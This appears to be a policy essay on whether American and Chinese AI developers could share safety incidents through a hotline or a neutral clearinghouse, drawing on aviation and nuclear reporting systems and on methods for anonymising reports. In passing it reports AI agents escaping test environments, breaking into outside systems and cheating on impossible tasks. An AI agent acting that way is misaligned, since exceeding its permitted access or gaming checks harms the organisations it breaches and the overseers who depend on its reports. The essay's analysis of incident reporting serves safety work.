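According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese leaders see hotlines as seatbelts that encourage a speeding driver, because hotlines make it safer for the United States to operate near China's coast, which China wants it to stop doing. Chinese strategists also treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick call reduces that chance. Nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has chosen a response, which can take days. A junior official who spoke sooner would risk accusations of foreign influence. This casts doubt on Karson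 and Koh's hope that the Cyberspace Administration would pass warnings straight to technical staff.

Supporters of a channel reply that both sides have to get into the habit of using it. Karson and Koh would keep theirs working through regular exchanges outside emergencies. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) argues that China's silences are a reason to try harder, since Washington and Moscow built a shared culture of crisis communication only after the Cuban missile crisis. He has also suggested a text-based line on which an official can acknowledge a message without formally replying. That would suit AI incidents well because a warning about faulty software, unlike a president's call to calm a crisis, is useful as soon as the right person reads it.

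Routine use trains the people who run a channel, but it does not stop their leaders from closing it. China cancelled several military dialogues in 2022 in retaliation for the Taiwan visit, and Freeman and McFarland describe suspending routine contacts as its usual practice in a crisis. The channel would probably work best when criminals misuse a model or when both countries run the same flawed software, because Beijing would want to know. It would be least reliable after an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese ministry's systems, when a message about American intentions would matter most.

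Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit for the defence link's success in 2020 to unofficial contacts, who had told American defence officials what China feared. They recommend supporting channels that neither government is likely to suspend, including non-governmental ones. They are writing about military crises, and their unofficial contacts include retired generals but not companies. Still, the direct line worked best when go-betweens had prepared the call, which helps the case for an intermediary.

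### The argument for keeping quiet

Bessent, who negotiates the incident channel, also argues for staying ahead. He told CNBC in November that the American laboratories' lead is the country's best protection against foreign AI, and called the laboratories "our shield", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). The argument is that whoever has the better model can find and repair weaknesses in their own software before an attacker with a worse model finds them, so anything that helps China catch up weakens the defence, even if it makes Chinese models safer. Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with defenders has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but MacCarthy and Schonander report that it included no Chinese institution and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

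Safety work can help a rival in several ways. Some safety techniques also improve performance. One example, cited in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, points out that testers often need special methods to bring out a dangerous ability, and anyone who receives the full test also gets those methods. Even the result alone can steer a competitor towards research it would not have thought promising.

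Suppose a developer finds that its agents cheat on impossible tasks, and that they cheat less when it changes how it scores their work. It could warn others that agents cheat, add that scoring is the cause, or explain the new scoring method in full. Each added detail makes the report more useful for safety but also reveals more about how the developer trains its models.

Two officials can agree on what a safety finding would do and still disagree about whether to share it. Let r be how much safer the leading country becomes if its rival adopts the finding, g how much the finding improves the rival's models, and w the weight the leader gives to that improvement. Sharing is worthwhile if r is greater than w times g. If r is 3 and g is 2, an official who sets w at 1 would share the finding, and one who sets it at 2 would not.

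Bucknall and colleagues give a Cold War example in which r was high and g was low. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries were safer if neither set off a weapon by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A fix for software that everyone uses is similar. A capability warning is nearly the opposite, since it can help the rival immediately but may make nobody safer for months.

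A lead offers only limited protection. It does not stop American AI agents from escaping American laboratories, as they did in July. It helps only partly against a Chinese agent that gets out by accident, because American defenders would still do better if someone told them how. American and Chinese researchers would also still have some communication without a clearinghouse. China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors on American researchers' AI safety papers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

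### Accusations of copying and Chinese suspicion

In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from the start. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among the six, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

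Firms like these are also the members a clearinghouse would most need. An American company that joined would be sending safety findings to businesses that its government accuses of theft, and its board might find that hard to defend whether or not the accusation is true. Refusing to share warnings would not prevent distillation, though, because a firm needs only enough access to a model to query it.

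Many in China suspect that the United States wants safety talks to hold China back. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in the talks to fear that Beijing was gaining an advantage, and expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told The Straits Times that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem.

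The suspicion has some basis. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has written that the dialogue should aim for agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI". He also wants modest constraints on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, advise against this, warning that China would see pressure on its open-source models as a backdoor way to make it less competitive. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

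A Chinese developer has its own reasons not to share safety information. If it reports that its AI agents escaped, American officials could cite the report as proof that Chinese AI is dangerous and needs more restrictions. If it warns of a new capability, they could conclude that the existing restrictions are too weak. An intermediary could hide which Chinese company sent the report, but this would help little if the American government responded with measures against all Chinese developers.

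### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four kinds of danger in cooperating on safety research. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly built software. They conclude that rivals may be best suited to work together on verification mechanisms, which check claims about an AI system or its use, and on shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for safety work. American and Soviet scientists similarly worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements.

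This supports a common reporting form and shared definitions of an incident, because both count as protocols. It is less relevant to what people would write on the form. The paper covers joint research, not urgent warnings, and does not measure the benefits of cooperation or determine which areas are best for it.

Thurnherr's scheme is closer to addressing what a clearinghouse would share. It covers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should tell an international network of similar institutes. Under the scheme, they should share information if it is not proprietary and could not advance AI capabilities or harm national security if it leaked. If it clearly fails either test, they should keep it out of the network for now. If they are unsure, they should decide case by case.

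| Tier | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Definitions of an AI incident, standards for testing and risk management, testing software | Share with the network |
| "Gray area" | Early safety research, capability forecasts, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading developers, test results before release, model weights | Keep out of the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

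The network's founding members did not include China, so Thurnherr was recommending this much caution towards mostly friendly governments. Under the same scheme, a clearinghouse could freely share little beyond definitions and standards. Most safety findings would fall into the grey area. Capability warnings about unreleased models would be in the top tier. A full account of how agents escaped would probably be there too, since it shows where a developer's defences are weak. Thurnherr accepts that institutes could share less detailed incident reports. A clearinghouse would produce that kind of report, provided it kept enough detail for an engineer to act on.

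But the scheme was not built for warning a rival. Its listed benefits are consensus, trust and greater capacity among the institutes. The main reason to warn a rival is missing from the list, which is that the rival's agents could harm the sender's own country if nobody tells the rival about a flaw.

### Where the positions part

If companies report to their own governments as frankly as they would to an intermediary, the intermediary loses its main advantage. It may also be unable to keep its promise of anonymity when only a few companies could have written a report. Direct government contact involves no such promise, since each side always knows which government it is dealing with.

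Godek and Elmgren propose that the two governments review serious incidents together. A clearinghouse would also need at least some access to the evidence to find out what happened, so both plans depend on rivals showing each other things they would rather hide. Opponents of sharing expect the recipient of a warning to use it for an attack before others have repaired the flaw. That objection applies at least as strongly to a government channel, because governments employ the people who carry out such attacks.

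Neither government has to let its companies take part in a clearinghouse. Officials could demand to see reports first or forbid them altogether, and it is unclear whether companies could legally send technical findings to a body with members in both countries. Direct government contact faces fewer of these obstacles because the officials who would have to give permission are the ones making contact.

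A clearinghouse also needs an organisation to run it, either a new one or an existing incident database or industry body with a wider remit. The host state must be acceptable to both sides and must not pressure the staff. The clearinghouse must also protect its records of companies' most embarrassing failures from intelligence services. Direct government contact requires neither a third country nor a central archive, and sharing nothing avoids all these requirements.

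## Will companies report candidly? Aviation and nuclear power

A clearinghouse is worth having only if developers tell it things they would keep from a rival or a regulator. Pilots and nuclear operators have reported their own failures to outside bodies for decades, though both industries started doing so only after a disaster.

### TWA flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington, when it struck a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and gone down to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. (The FAA, or Federal Aviation Administration, regulates American aviation.)

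Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's monthly safety newsletter, *CALLBACK* (2026). Connell (2017), who directed the reporting system that grew out of the crash, adds that the FAA heard about the near miss at the time. If she is right, the regulator received the warning but did not pass it on to other airlines, so the problem was not a lack of candour. That is an argument for a body whose main job is to pass warnings on.

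### Why the FAA turned to NASA

In spring 1975 the FAA invited pilots and others to report safety problems directly to it, and offered to waive penalties for many of the mistakes they admitted. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the offer failed to persuade them because they were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Reporting schemes had disappointed since the 1940s for much the same reason.

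The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA researched aviation but had no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA paid for it and still offered leniency.

This is the closest thing aviation has to a test of whether people are more candid with a third party, since the recipient of the reports changed while the regulator stayed the same. It is a poor test because Reynard gives no count of the reports that the FAA's own scheme attracted, and because NASA redesigned the scheme when it took over. An industry committee helped with the redesign, which was a major factor in the system's success according to the FAA's *NASA Reporting*.

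NASA was also neutral only in a limited sense, since it was separate from the FAA but part of the same government. That was enough for American pilots, who feared the FAA and not the federal government as a whole, but a Chinese developer would see little difference between two American agencies.

### From the form to the alert

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills out a paper or online form describing what happened. A strip on the form contains the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts with aviation experience screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look for anything urgent and group reports of the same event.

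An analyst may then telephone the reporter. Reynard values these calls because they build rapport and help establish why somebody made a mistake, which investigators often can't work out after a fatal crash. Next, the analysts remove the names of people and companies and send the strip back with a time stamp. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report, so only the reporter has proof of who filed it. But this also means NASA can't ask the reporter another question six months later. An AI clearinghouse that wanted to tell a sender how many other members had the same flaw would need to be able to contact the sender for longer.

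If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross on closed pavement after such an alert. NASA can't order repairs. It also doesn't verify reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so the recipient investigates the alleged hazard. A clearinghouse could handle software flaws the same way.

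### What the protection covers

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Under use immunity, the FAA may not use the report itself against anyone. Under transactional immunity, the person who reported escapes the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The current rules, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), combine the two as follows.

| What the person reports | What NASA does with the name | If the FAA learns of it from another source |
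|---|---|---|
| An unintended violation, within ten days | Removes it | The FAA may record a violation but imposes no fine or suspension |
| A deliberate violation, or one within five years of an earlier one | Removes it | The FAA may impose the usual penalty |
| An accident | Sends it to accident investigators and the FAA | No protection |
| A crime | Sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA | No protection |

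The FAA narrowed the original waiver in 1979 after a period of controversy, with the agreement of the industry advisers. Reynard thinks the broader version would eventually have ended the whole programme. He also thinks a reporting system could succeed without the waiver but not without use immunity. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because a government gives up less by promising not to use a report than by promising not to punish the company that sent it.

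The exclusions are less encouraging. Under rules like these, a report on OpenAI's May near miss would have stayed confidential, but a report on the July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have gone to the authorities with OpenAI's name on it, as an accident or a possible crime. People in aviation report candidly on events that did little harm. A clearinghouse that also promised confidentiality for serious incidents would offer more than the ASRS ever has.

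It would also need the promise in writing from people with the power to keep it. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes Connell on the "significant bureaucratic battle" over immunity in the 1970s. She stresses that the law names NASA as the recipient of the reports. A pilot who sent the same report to a well-meaning charity would not have that immunity.

### Ten thousand reports a month

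The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually gets more than 10,000. It has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. The FAA's 2021 rules state that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it, and that record probably explains some of the growth. Some also comes from technology that lets airlines send NASA copies of reports their staff filed internally.

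Reporters are often frank. When about 297,000 reports had been filed, Reynard found that people admitted to human error in more than 70% of reports. He also came to doubt that any report was trivial, because several that looked trivial separately could point to a serious problem when analysts read them together.

But the number of reports isn't a measure of how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to report. In February 2026 airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, about 18 times as many as the 260 from mechanics, but they may not have run into trouble 18 times as often. Annual intake fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is little evidence about the safety of the flights that remained. When reports to a separate American programme fell in 2025, the foundation behind it could not tell whether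 safety had improved or staff had stopped taking part (AIN, 2025). A clearinghouse for AI would face the same difficulty. If Chinese developers sent it twice as many reports as American ones, they might have worse safeguards or be more honest about their problems.

Few reports lead to an alert. NASA issued 36 in February 2026, one for every 246 reports. Most reports are useful, if at all, for research and training.

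The waiver also affects which mistakes people report. If there is a 40% chance that the FAA will learn of a mistake from a controller, a pilot can spend a few minutes filing a report and get valuable insurance against a suspension. If the chance is 2%, that insurance is worth a twentieth as much, and the pilot has to care about safety for its own sake to bother filing. Many pilots clearly do. But the chance of the Medicare breach being discovered without a report was much closer to 2% than to 40%, so a waiver would do little to encourage companies to report incidents like it.

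It is harder to establish whether the reports have prevented crashes. NASA says the ASRS contributed considerably to the Sterile Cockpit Rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential tasks at critical stages of a flight, and played a part in the origins of the system that warns pilots of possible collisions. NASA also concedes that nobody can count accidents that did not happen. Railways in the United States and aviation authorities in Britain, Canada and Brazil have copied the model, so people who know the work believe in it. But most of the favourable evidence comes from the people who run the system.

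### Nuclear operators and the Cold War divide

The ASRS shows that individuals will report. It is weaker evidence that companies will, because a pilot can file without asking the airline and the airline's name is removed from the report. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because the members of its reporting system are companies from rival blocs.

In May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident and six months before the Berlin Wall fell, the world's nuclear operators met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that nearly all of the 150 organisations then running nuclear plants, in 31 countries, came to sign the charter. According to WANO, they had concluded that "an event at one plant impacted every plant". Lord Marshall, a British utility chairman, told them it was "sad that we have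 needed accidents to persuade us". The operators also hoped to improve their industry's public image.

WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Tokyo and Moscow and an office in London. Operators belong to a centre mainly by geography, so plants in Ukraine, Hungary and Bulgaria dealt with Moscow. According to a WANO presentation, each centre answers to a board from its own region for the quality of its work and to London for carrying out common policies. A Soviet plant manager could therefore join a worldwide body without dealing mainly with Americans. Kydd's work on mediators suggests a similar arrangement for AI, with staff whom each side regards as its own.

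WANO members exchange reports on events at their plants, and since 1998 WANO has also published reports on the most significant lessons. It also runs peer reviews, in which a team of experts visits a plant to examine how people work there. The first took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992.

Peer reviews can find problems that a company hasn't noticed and so can't report. In the Medicare case, even a promise of anonymity would not have produced an earlier report, because nobody at OpenAI had looked at the old test runs. A visiting engineer who asked to see the logs might have found the breach.

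Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs to WANO, which now has more than 125 members operating over 460 reactors. How candidly they report is less clear, and WANO does not appear to publish how many events each member reports. John Ritch, who headed the nuclear industry's trade association, described WANO's work as "largely unpublicized" in a letter quoted in World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. This secrecy presumably helps members to speak freely, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether they do. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, when WANO was almost 22 years old, it appointed a commission of 14 chief executives and other senior managers from 12 countries. The commission recommended strengthening and restructuring WANO, among other changes, so WANO's own members evidently thought the earlier arrangements had been too weak.

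### Reporting through governments

Governments run a parallel system, which does publish its totals. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, set up an exchange of incident reports in 1978. In 1983 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has a far wider membership, opened the exchange to all its members with nuclear power. Now called the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, it had 37 participating countries in 2022. The United States, China, Russia and Ukraine have all taken part. Each country designates the users who may submit reports, as the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* explains, so people abroad can read about an event through the system only if one of those users reports it.

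The international nuclear reporting system receives few reports. The NEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2020) counts 246 for 2015 to 2017, or a little over two per country per year. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received more than 246 reports on an average working day in 2023. The comparison is partly unfair because the nuclear system requires a detailed analysis of a significant event, while the ASRS accepts a few paragraphs about a missed altitude. But the nuclear system is also meant to collect near misses and minor events, which can hardly be so rare.

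The total number of reports has also fallen. The NEA's earlier summaries list 342 reports for the three years to June 1999 and 258 for 2012 to 2014 (NEA (2019)). Plants may have become safer, or countries may have lost interest in reporting. The 2020 edition asks national organisations to provide enough resources for timely reports, which suggests that some do not.

The same edition notes that plants were still reporting events similar to those of previous years, and infers that operators had not always applied the earlier lessons. This should temper hopes for any clearinghouse, because recipients may not act on a warning even when the company reports candidly and the staff write the warning well.

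Without WANO's figures, outsiders cannot determine whether companies tell WANO more than governments tell the IAEA. If they do, that would be strong evidence for choosing an intermediary that serves developers over a channel between officials.

### After Russia invaded Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested whether these exchanges could survive open hostility. On 31 March, WANO's board moved Energoatom, which runs Ukraine's working nuclear plants, from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The war was not the only cause, since Energoatom had agreed in 2019 that the Paris centre would carry out its peer reviews from 2022, as World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reported.

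The Chornobyl plant, which Russian troops had seized, followed in July. Its management complained that the Moscow centre had never condemned Russia's actions, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022). But the plant stayed in WANO because its management still wanted to learn from other plants. Because WANO had several centres, a member could leave the Moscow centre without leaving the association.

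WANO's work in Russia continued. The Russian industry outlet Atommedia (2024) reported that experts spent three weeks in 2024 assessing the Leningrad plant with a WANO method, partly remotely. A WANO peer review of the Smolensk plant was due in August 2025, according to Atommedia (2025). These reviews are weaker evidence that Russian and Western engineers still speak frankly to each other, since a regional centre can find reviewers in its own region.

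Other bodies broke off contact. The European Nuclear Society suspended its activities with organisations linked to the Russian state in March 2022 (*Message from the ENS Board of Directors*, 2022). The OECD suspended Russia from its Nuclear Energy Agency from May, according to Interfax's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended* (2022). Norway had spent more than €2 billion over nearly three decades on nuclear safety in northern Russia. It froze its funding, and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, then ended the partnership (Nilsen, *Russia Pauses Nuclear Safety Cooperation With Norway in the North*, 2022). The IAEA, however, kept working with Russia, and IAEA (2025) describes a safety review at the Novovoronezh plant in January 2025.

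Company control alone does not explain which exchanges survived, because the IAEA, which belongs to governments, continued as well as WANO. Both include nearly every country with nuclear power. The arrangements that stopped were a partnership between two countries and two bodies with a mainly Western or European identity. For AI, this is an argument against Karson and Koh's preference for only two parties. If a clearinghouse also had members in Canada, Singapore and France, it would still have other work to do and members who wanted it to continue if Washington and Beijing quarrelled.

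Sanctions have so far strained WANO less than one might expect. The European Union has largely spared Rosatom since 2022 because the company supplies nuclear technology and fuel, according to OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports* (2026). In 2024 Rosatom's subsidiaries provided about 15% of the EU's enriched uranium and met 20% of American demand. There appears to be no public account of sanctions stopping a WANO review or report. But nobody knows how WANO would have fared if Western governments had sanctioned Rosatom as severely as Russian banks. American developers depend much less on DeepSeek or Alibaba than Western utilities do on Russian fuel, so Washington would have less reason to make an exception for a Chinese firm.

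### How far AI developers resemble them

The content of nuclear reports gives some grounds for optimism. The NEA sorts the lessons of 2015 to 2017 into human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. They concern matters like maintenance procedures and diesel generators, which an operator can describe without revealing much. Some of the lessons also apply to AI developers. The NEA found that plants needed to supervise contractors better, and Anthropic's three break-ins happened after an outside partner's test environment stayed connected to the internet. Developers could probably be candid about errors of this sort, but aviation and nuclear power offer little evidence that they would be as candid about training methods or new capabilities.

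As with nuclear operators, a disaster at one AI developer could bring restrictions on all of them. The reporting duty that Australia is considering after the Medicare breach, for example, would presumably apply to OpenAI's competitors too. But nuclear operators seldom compete across borders. A French utility doesn't win customers when a Japanese reactor shuts down, whereas an AI developer might well win some from a rival whose agents had just caused a scandal.

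For the same reason, WANO's peer reviews would be the hardest part to copy. An American laboratory would not let engineers from a Chinese competitor read its training logs, and its government might not allow it to. Independent reviewers such as METR could do some of this work. Each side could use its own reviewers, while the clearinghouse would set the method and exchange the conclusions. That would resemble WANO's regional centres more than its international teams.

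The legal protection is also harder to reproduce. American pilots feared penalties from the FAA, and the FAA could waive them. No single authority has that power over both American and Chinese developers. Each government could promise only that it would not use the reports itself, and neither can stop customers from leaving.

WANO's history at least suggests starting with national bodies. WANO modelled many of its programmes on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American operators created after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, ten years before the meeting in Moscow. American and Chinese developers could each start with their own clearinghouse, under their own government's law, and connect the two once members had seen that reporting did them no harm. The drawback is that this could take another ten years.

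The few companies that train the most advanced AI models would also find it harder than pilots to report anonymously. A pilot's report is hard to trace because it is one of more than 100,000 submitted each year by people who fly the same aircraft into the same airports.

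## Can a report be anonymous when few companies could have written it?

Few companies train models advanced enough to have been involved in the most serious incidents of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted just over 30 models at or above the scale of GPT-4 by June 2025, and some developers had trained several of them. In its search, Epoch AI looked hardest at seven companies it knew had enough hardware (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance). That list leaves out Anthropic and DeepSeek, so a dozen is a reasonable guess at how many developers could have had a given incident. If a clearinghouse removes only the sender's name from a report, its members can still narrow the source to about a dozen companies.

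### From one in twelve to two in three

Suppose one of twelve developers submits an anonymous report about agents that escaped from a test environment. At first, a rival would give each developer a 1/12 probability of being the source. The report then mentions that the agents worked in teams and used a particular package service. Only four of the twelve developers run agents that way, so the probability for each of those four rises to 1/4.

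A rumour then spreads that one of the four, company A, has abruptly shut down its test machines. Suppose people are six times as likely to hear this rumour if A is the source as they are if any of the other three is. Bayes' rule tells the rival how to use it. Multiply each company's probability by how likely the rumour would be if that company were the source, then divide by the total:

P(A is the source) = (1/4 × 6) ÷ (1/4 × 6 + 3 × 1/4 × 1) = 6/9

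The rival is now 67% sure, although nobody at the clearinghouse has named anyone.

If staff had left out the package service, eight companies would have fitted the description, and the same rumour would have raised the probability that A was the source to 6/13, or 46%. Staff could also have held the report for some months and removed the date. Readers would not know whether the rumour and the report concerned the same event, so the rumour might be only twice as likely if A were the source as if another company were. The table gives the probability for A under each combination.

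| Companies that fit the details | No rumour | Rumour, prompt release | Rumour, delayed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 67% | 40% |
| 8 | 13% | 46% | 22% |
| 12 | 8% | 35% | 15% |

In the earlier example of when reporting is worthwhile, a developer could tolerate a 20% chance of exposure. If a rival's confidence about who wrote the report is a reasonable estimate of that chance, only three of these nine cases fall within the limit. Delay can also make exposure more likely, because it allows time for more rumours.

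The clearinghouse can't control what people learn elsewhere. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents from AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. Any of them could reveal a detail that identifies who sent a report.

### What k-anonymity promises

A table of records is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k − 1 others in every quasi-identifier, meaning a column that could help to identify someone. In medical records these columns include age and gender, and in incident reports they might be the developer's region, the kind of model and the month. *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) credits the idea of k-anonymity to Samarati and Sweeney. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025)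 gives two ways to achieve it: generalisation, which could replace "14 May" with "second quarter", and suppression, which deletes the entry.

Suppose a clearinghouse publishes four records that all read "Asian developer, coding agent, second quarter", so k is 4. If all four also report an escape, anyone who knows that a company is in the group knows that its agents escaped. *A-COMPASS* (2026) calls this a homogeneity attack. The standard remedy, l-diversity, requires each group to contain a variety of sensitive entries, but a clearinghouse can't invent incidents to create that variety.

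Outside knowledge can weaken privacy even when the entries vary. In an example from *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2007), Alice knows that her neighbours Charlie and Hannah both went to hospital. From the published records alone, she would put Charlie's chance of having flu at 2/5. But she also knows that Hannah has had a flu shot and Charlie hasn't, which raises her estimate to 10/19.

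Separate releases that are each 4-anonymous can also identify the sender when combined. If an alert to members fits companies A, B, C and D, and a later notice about the same event fits D, E, F and G, the sender is D. And k counts records, so if one developer sent all four reports in a group, k is still 4 even though the group contains only one company.

### What staff can do to a report

Staff can generalise the details of a report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what people should report when someone compromises an AI agent. To protect privacy, it recommends avoiding narrative text and using standard categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. Staff can do this quickly once the categories exist. But the paper also lists what an investigator needs, including the agent's message history, its memory,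 the tools it used and its exchanges with other agents. A category such as "escape through third-party software" protects the sender but omits which software an engineer should check. Staff would have to keep the full evidence and publish a small part of it.

Releasing reports in batches hides when each one arrived, but it also delays them. California's Office of Emergency Services must batch by the year, publishing an annual summary of "anonymized and aggregated" information on critical AI safety incidents from January 2027, according to the legal text on Counsel Stack. An incident that the office reviews just after one summary may wait almost a year for the next, and CalMatters (2025) notes that readers will not learn which models were involved. A clearinghouse could use smaller batches, but if it receives one report a month and releases five at a time, the first report in each batch waits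 four months.

A rival can also attack a batch by submitting four of the five reports itself, then subtracting them and studying the fifth. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that carefully planted reports could expose a competitor's incident even when the public sees only totals. Requiring each batch to include reports from several members would help, but it would make the wait longer.

Delay without batching keeps all the technical content and costs only time, so it suits safety findings better than incident reports.

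Rewriting a report removes its author's style, and AI can help. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an AI agent work out what gave an author away, then used its reasoning to guide a rewrite. The rewritten text was harder to trace and kept its meaning. The sender should still check the new text, which adds perhaps a day.

The facts in a text can identify its writer, as can its style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and asked an AI agent to identify them. It correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to identify than most. The agent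 also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted. A company's engineers reveal similar details in papers and talks.

Including transcripts of a model's output makes a report even harder to keep anonymous. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell apart text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In tests on other models, accuracy stayed above 90% even after a separate model had rephrased or translated the text. The researchers used ordinary chat answers from 2024 models, and the logs of an unreleased agent may be harder to attribute. Even so, staff should describe what an agent did in their own words and leave out its messages, though engineers will lose evidence of why it acted as it did.

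A more drastic method is to release only the lesson, such as "check whether your package service lets agents reach the internet". This is fast, and it protects the sender well because any member could have thought of the lesson without having an incident. For the same reason, recipients may not take the lesson seriously. For example, OpenAI's finding about persistence would lose the figures on unsolved exercises that make it convincing.

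The clearinghouse can also separate the people who know the source from those who write the alert. One team talks to the sender and passes on a file without names. The writers can't leak a name they don't have, and they can test the draft by trying to guess who sent it, perhaps with an agent like the one that Lermen and colleagues used. If they guess correctly, more details have to go. Each question from the writers must pass through the first team, which slows urgent work and can garble a technical point. (Protecting the stored names from spies and the host state is a separate problem.)

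### What cryptography can add

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that insurers pool data on AI incidents, and calls anonymising and aggregating it "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That is plausible when thousands of businesses use AI agents and any of them could have had the incident. When there are only a dozen developers, cryptography can protect what each one submits, but the published result may still identify a sender.

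Private set intersection lets two developers learn whether they have found the same weakness without showing each other their lists. It can work as follows:

1. Both developers write each weakness in an agreed form, such as the catalogue number of a software flaw, and a standard formula turns it into a large number x.
2. The first developer raises each of its numbers to a secret power a and sends the results to the second, which raises them to its own secret power b.
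3. The second developer's list goes through the same steps in the opposite order.
4. The developers compare the results. Since (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ, a weakness on both lists produces the same number twice.

With suitable arithmetic, neither developer can work out the other's unmatched entries. But a match tells each developer that the other has the weakness, so members who want anonymity would need a multi-party version that reveals only the number of matches. The method also misses a match if two engineers describe the same behaviour differently, and new kinds of agent misbehaviour rarely have catalogue numbers to match on instead. A dishonest developer could fill its list with guesses to find out what its rival has discovered.

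Related methods are fast enough for practical use. *SEPIA* (2009) describes software that finds connections between security events at different organisations without pooling their raw data. The software ran in nearly real time with 140 contributors.

Secure computation produces joint statistics from figures that nobody reveals. Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 1 and 7 escapes last year. Each splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. A might split 4 into 10, −9 and 3. Each developer then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums add up to 12, the total number of escapes, and no single piece gives away the figure it came from. (Real systems choose the pieces from a fixed range and wrap around at the end, so that their size reveals nothing either.)

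MIT researchers have used a more elaborate system, SCRAM, with real companies. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large firms contributed encrypted data on 50 security incidents, then used their separate secret keys together to decrypt only the result. All seven said they blocked unauthorised ports, which are network entrances that outsiders should not be able to use, yet attacks through such ports caused many of the most expensive losses. An AI clearinghouse could look for similar gaps between the safeguards developers believe they have and the ones that work.

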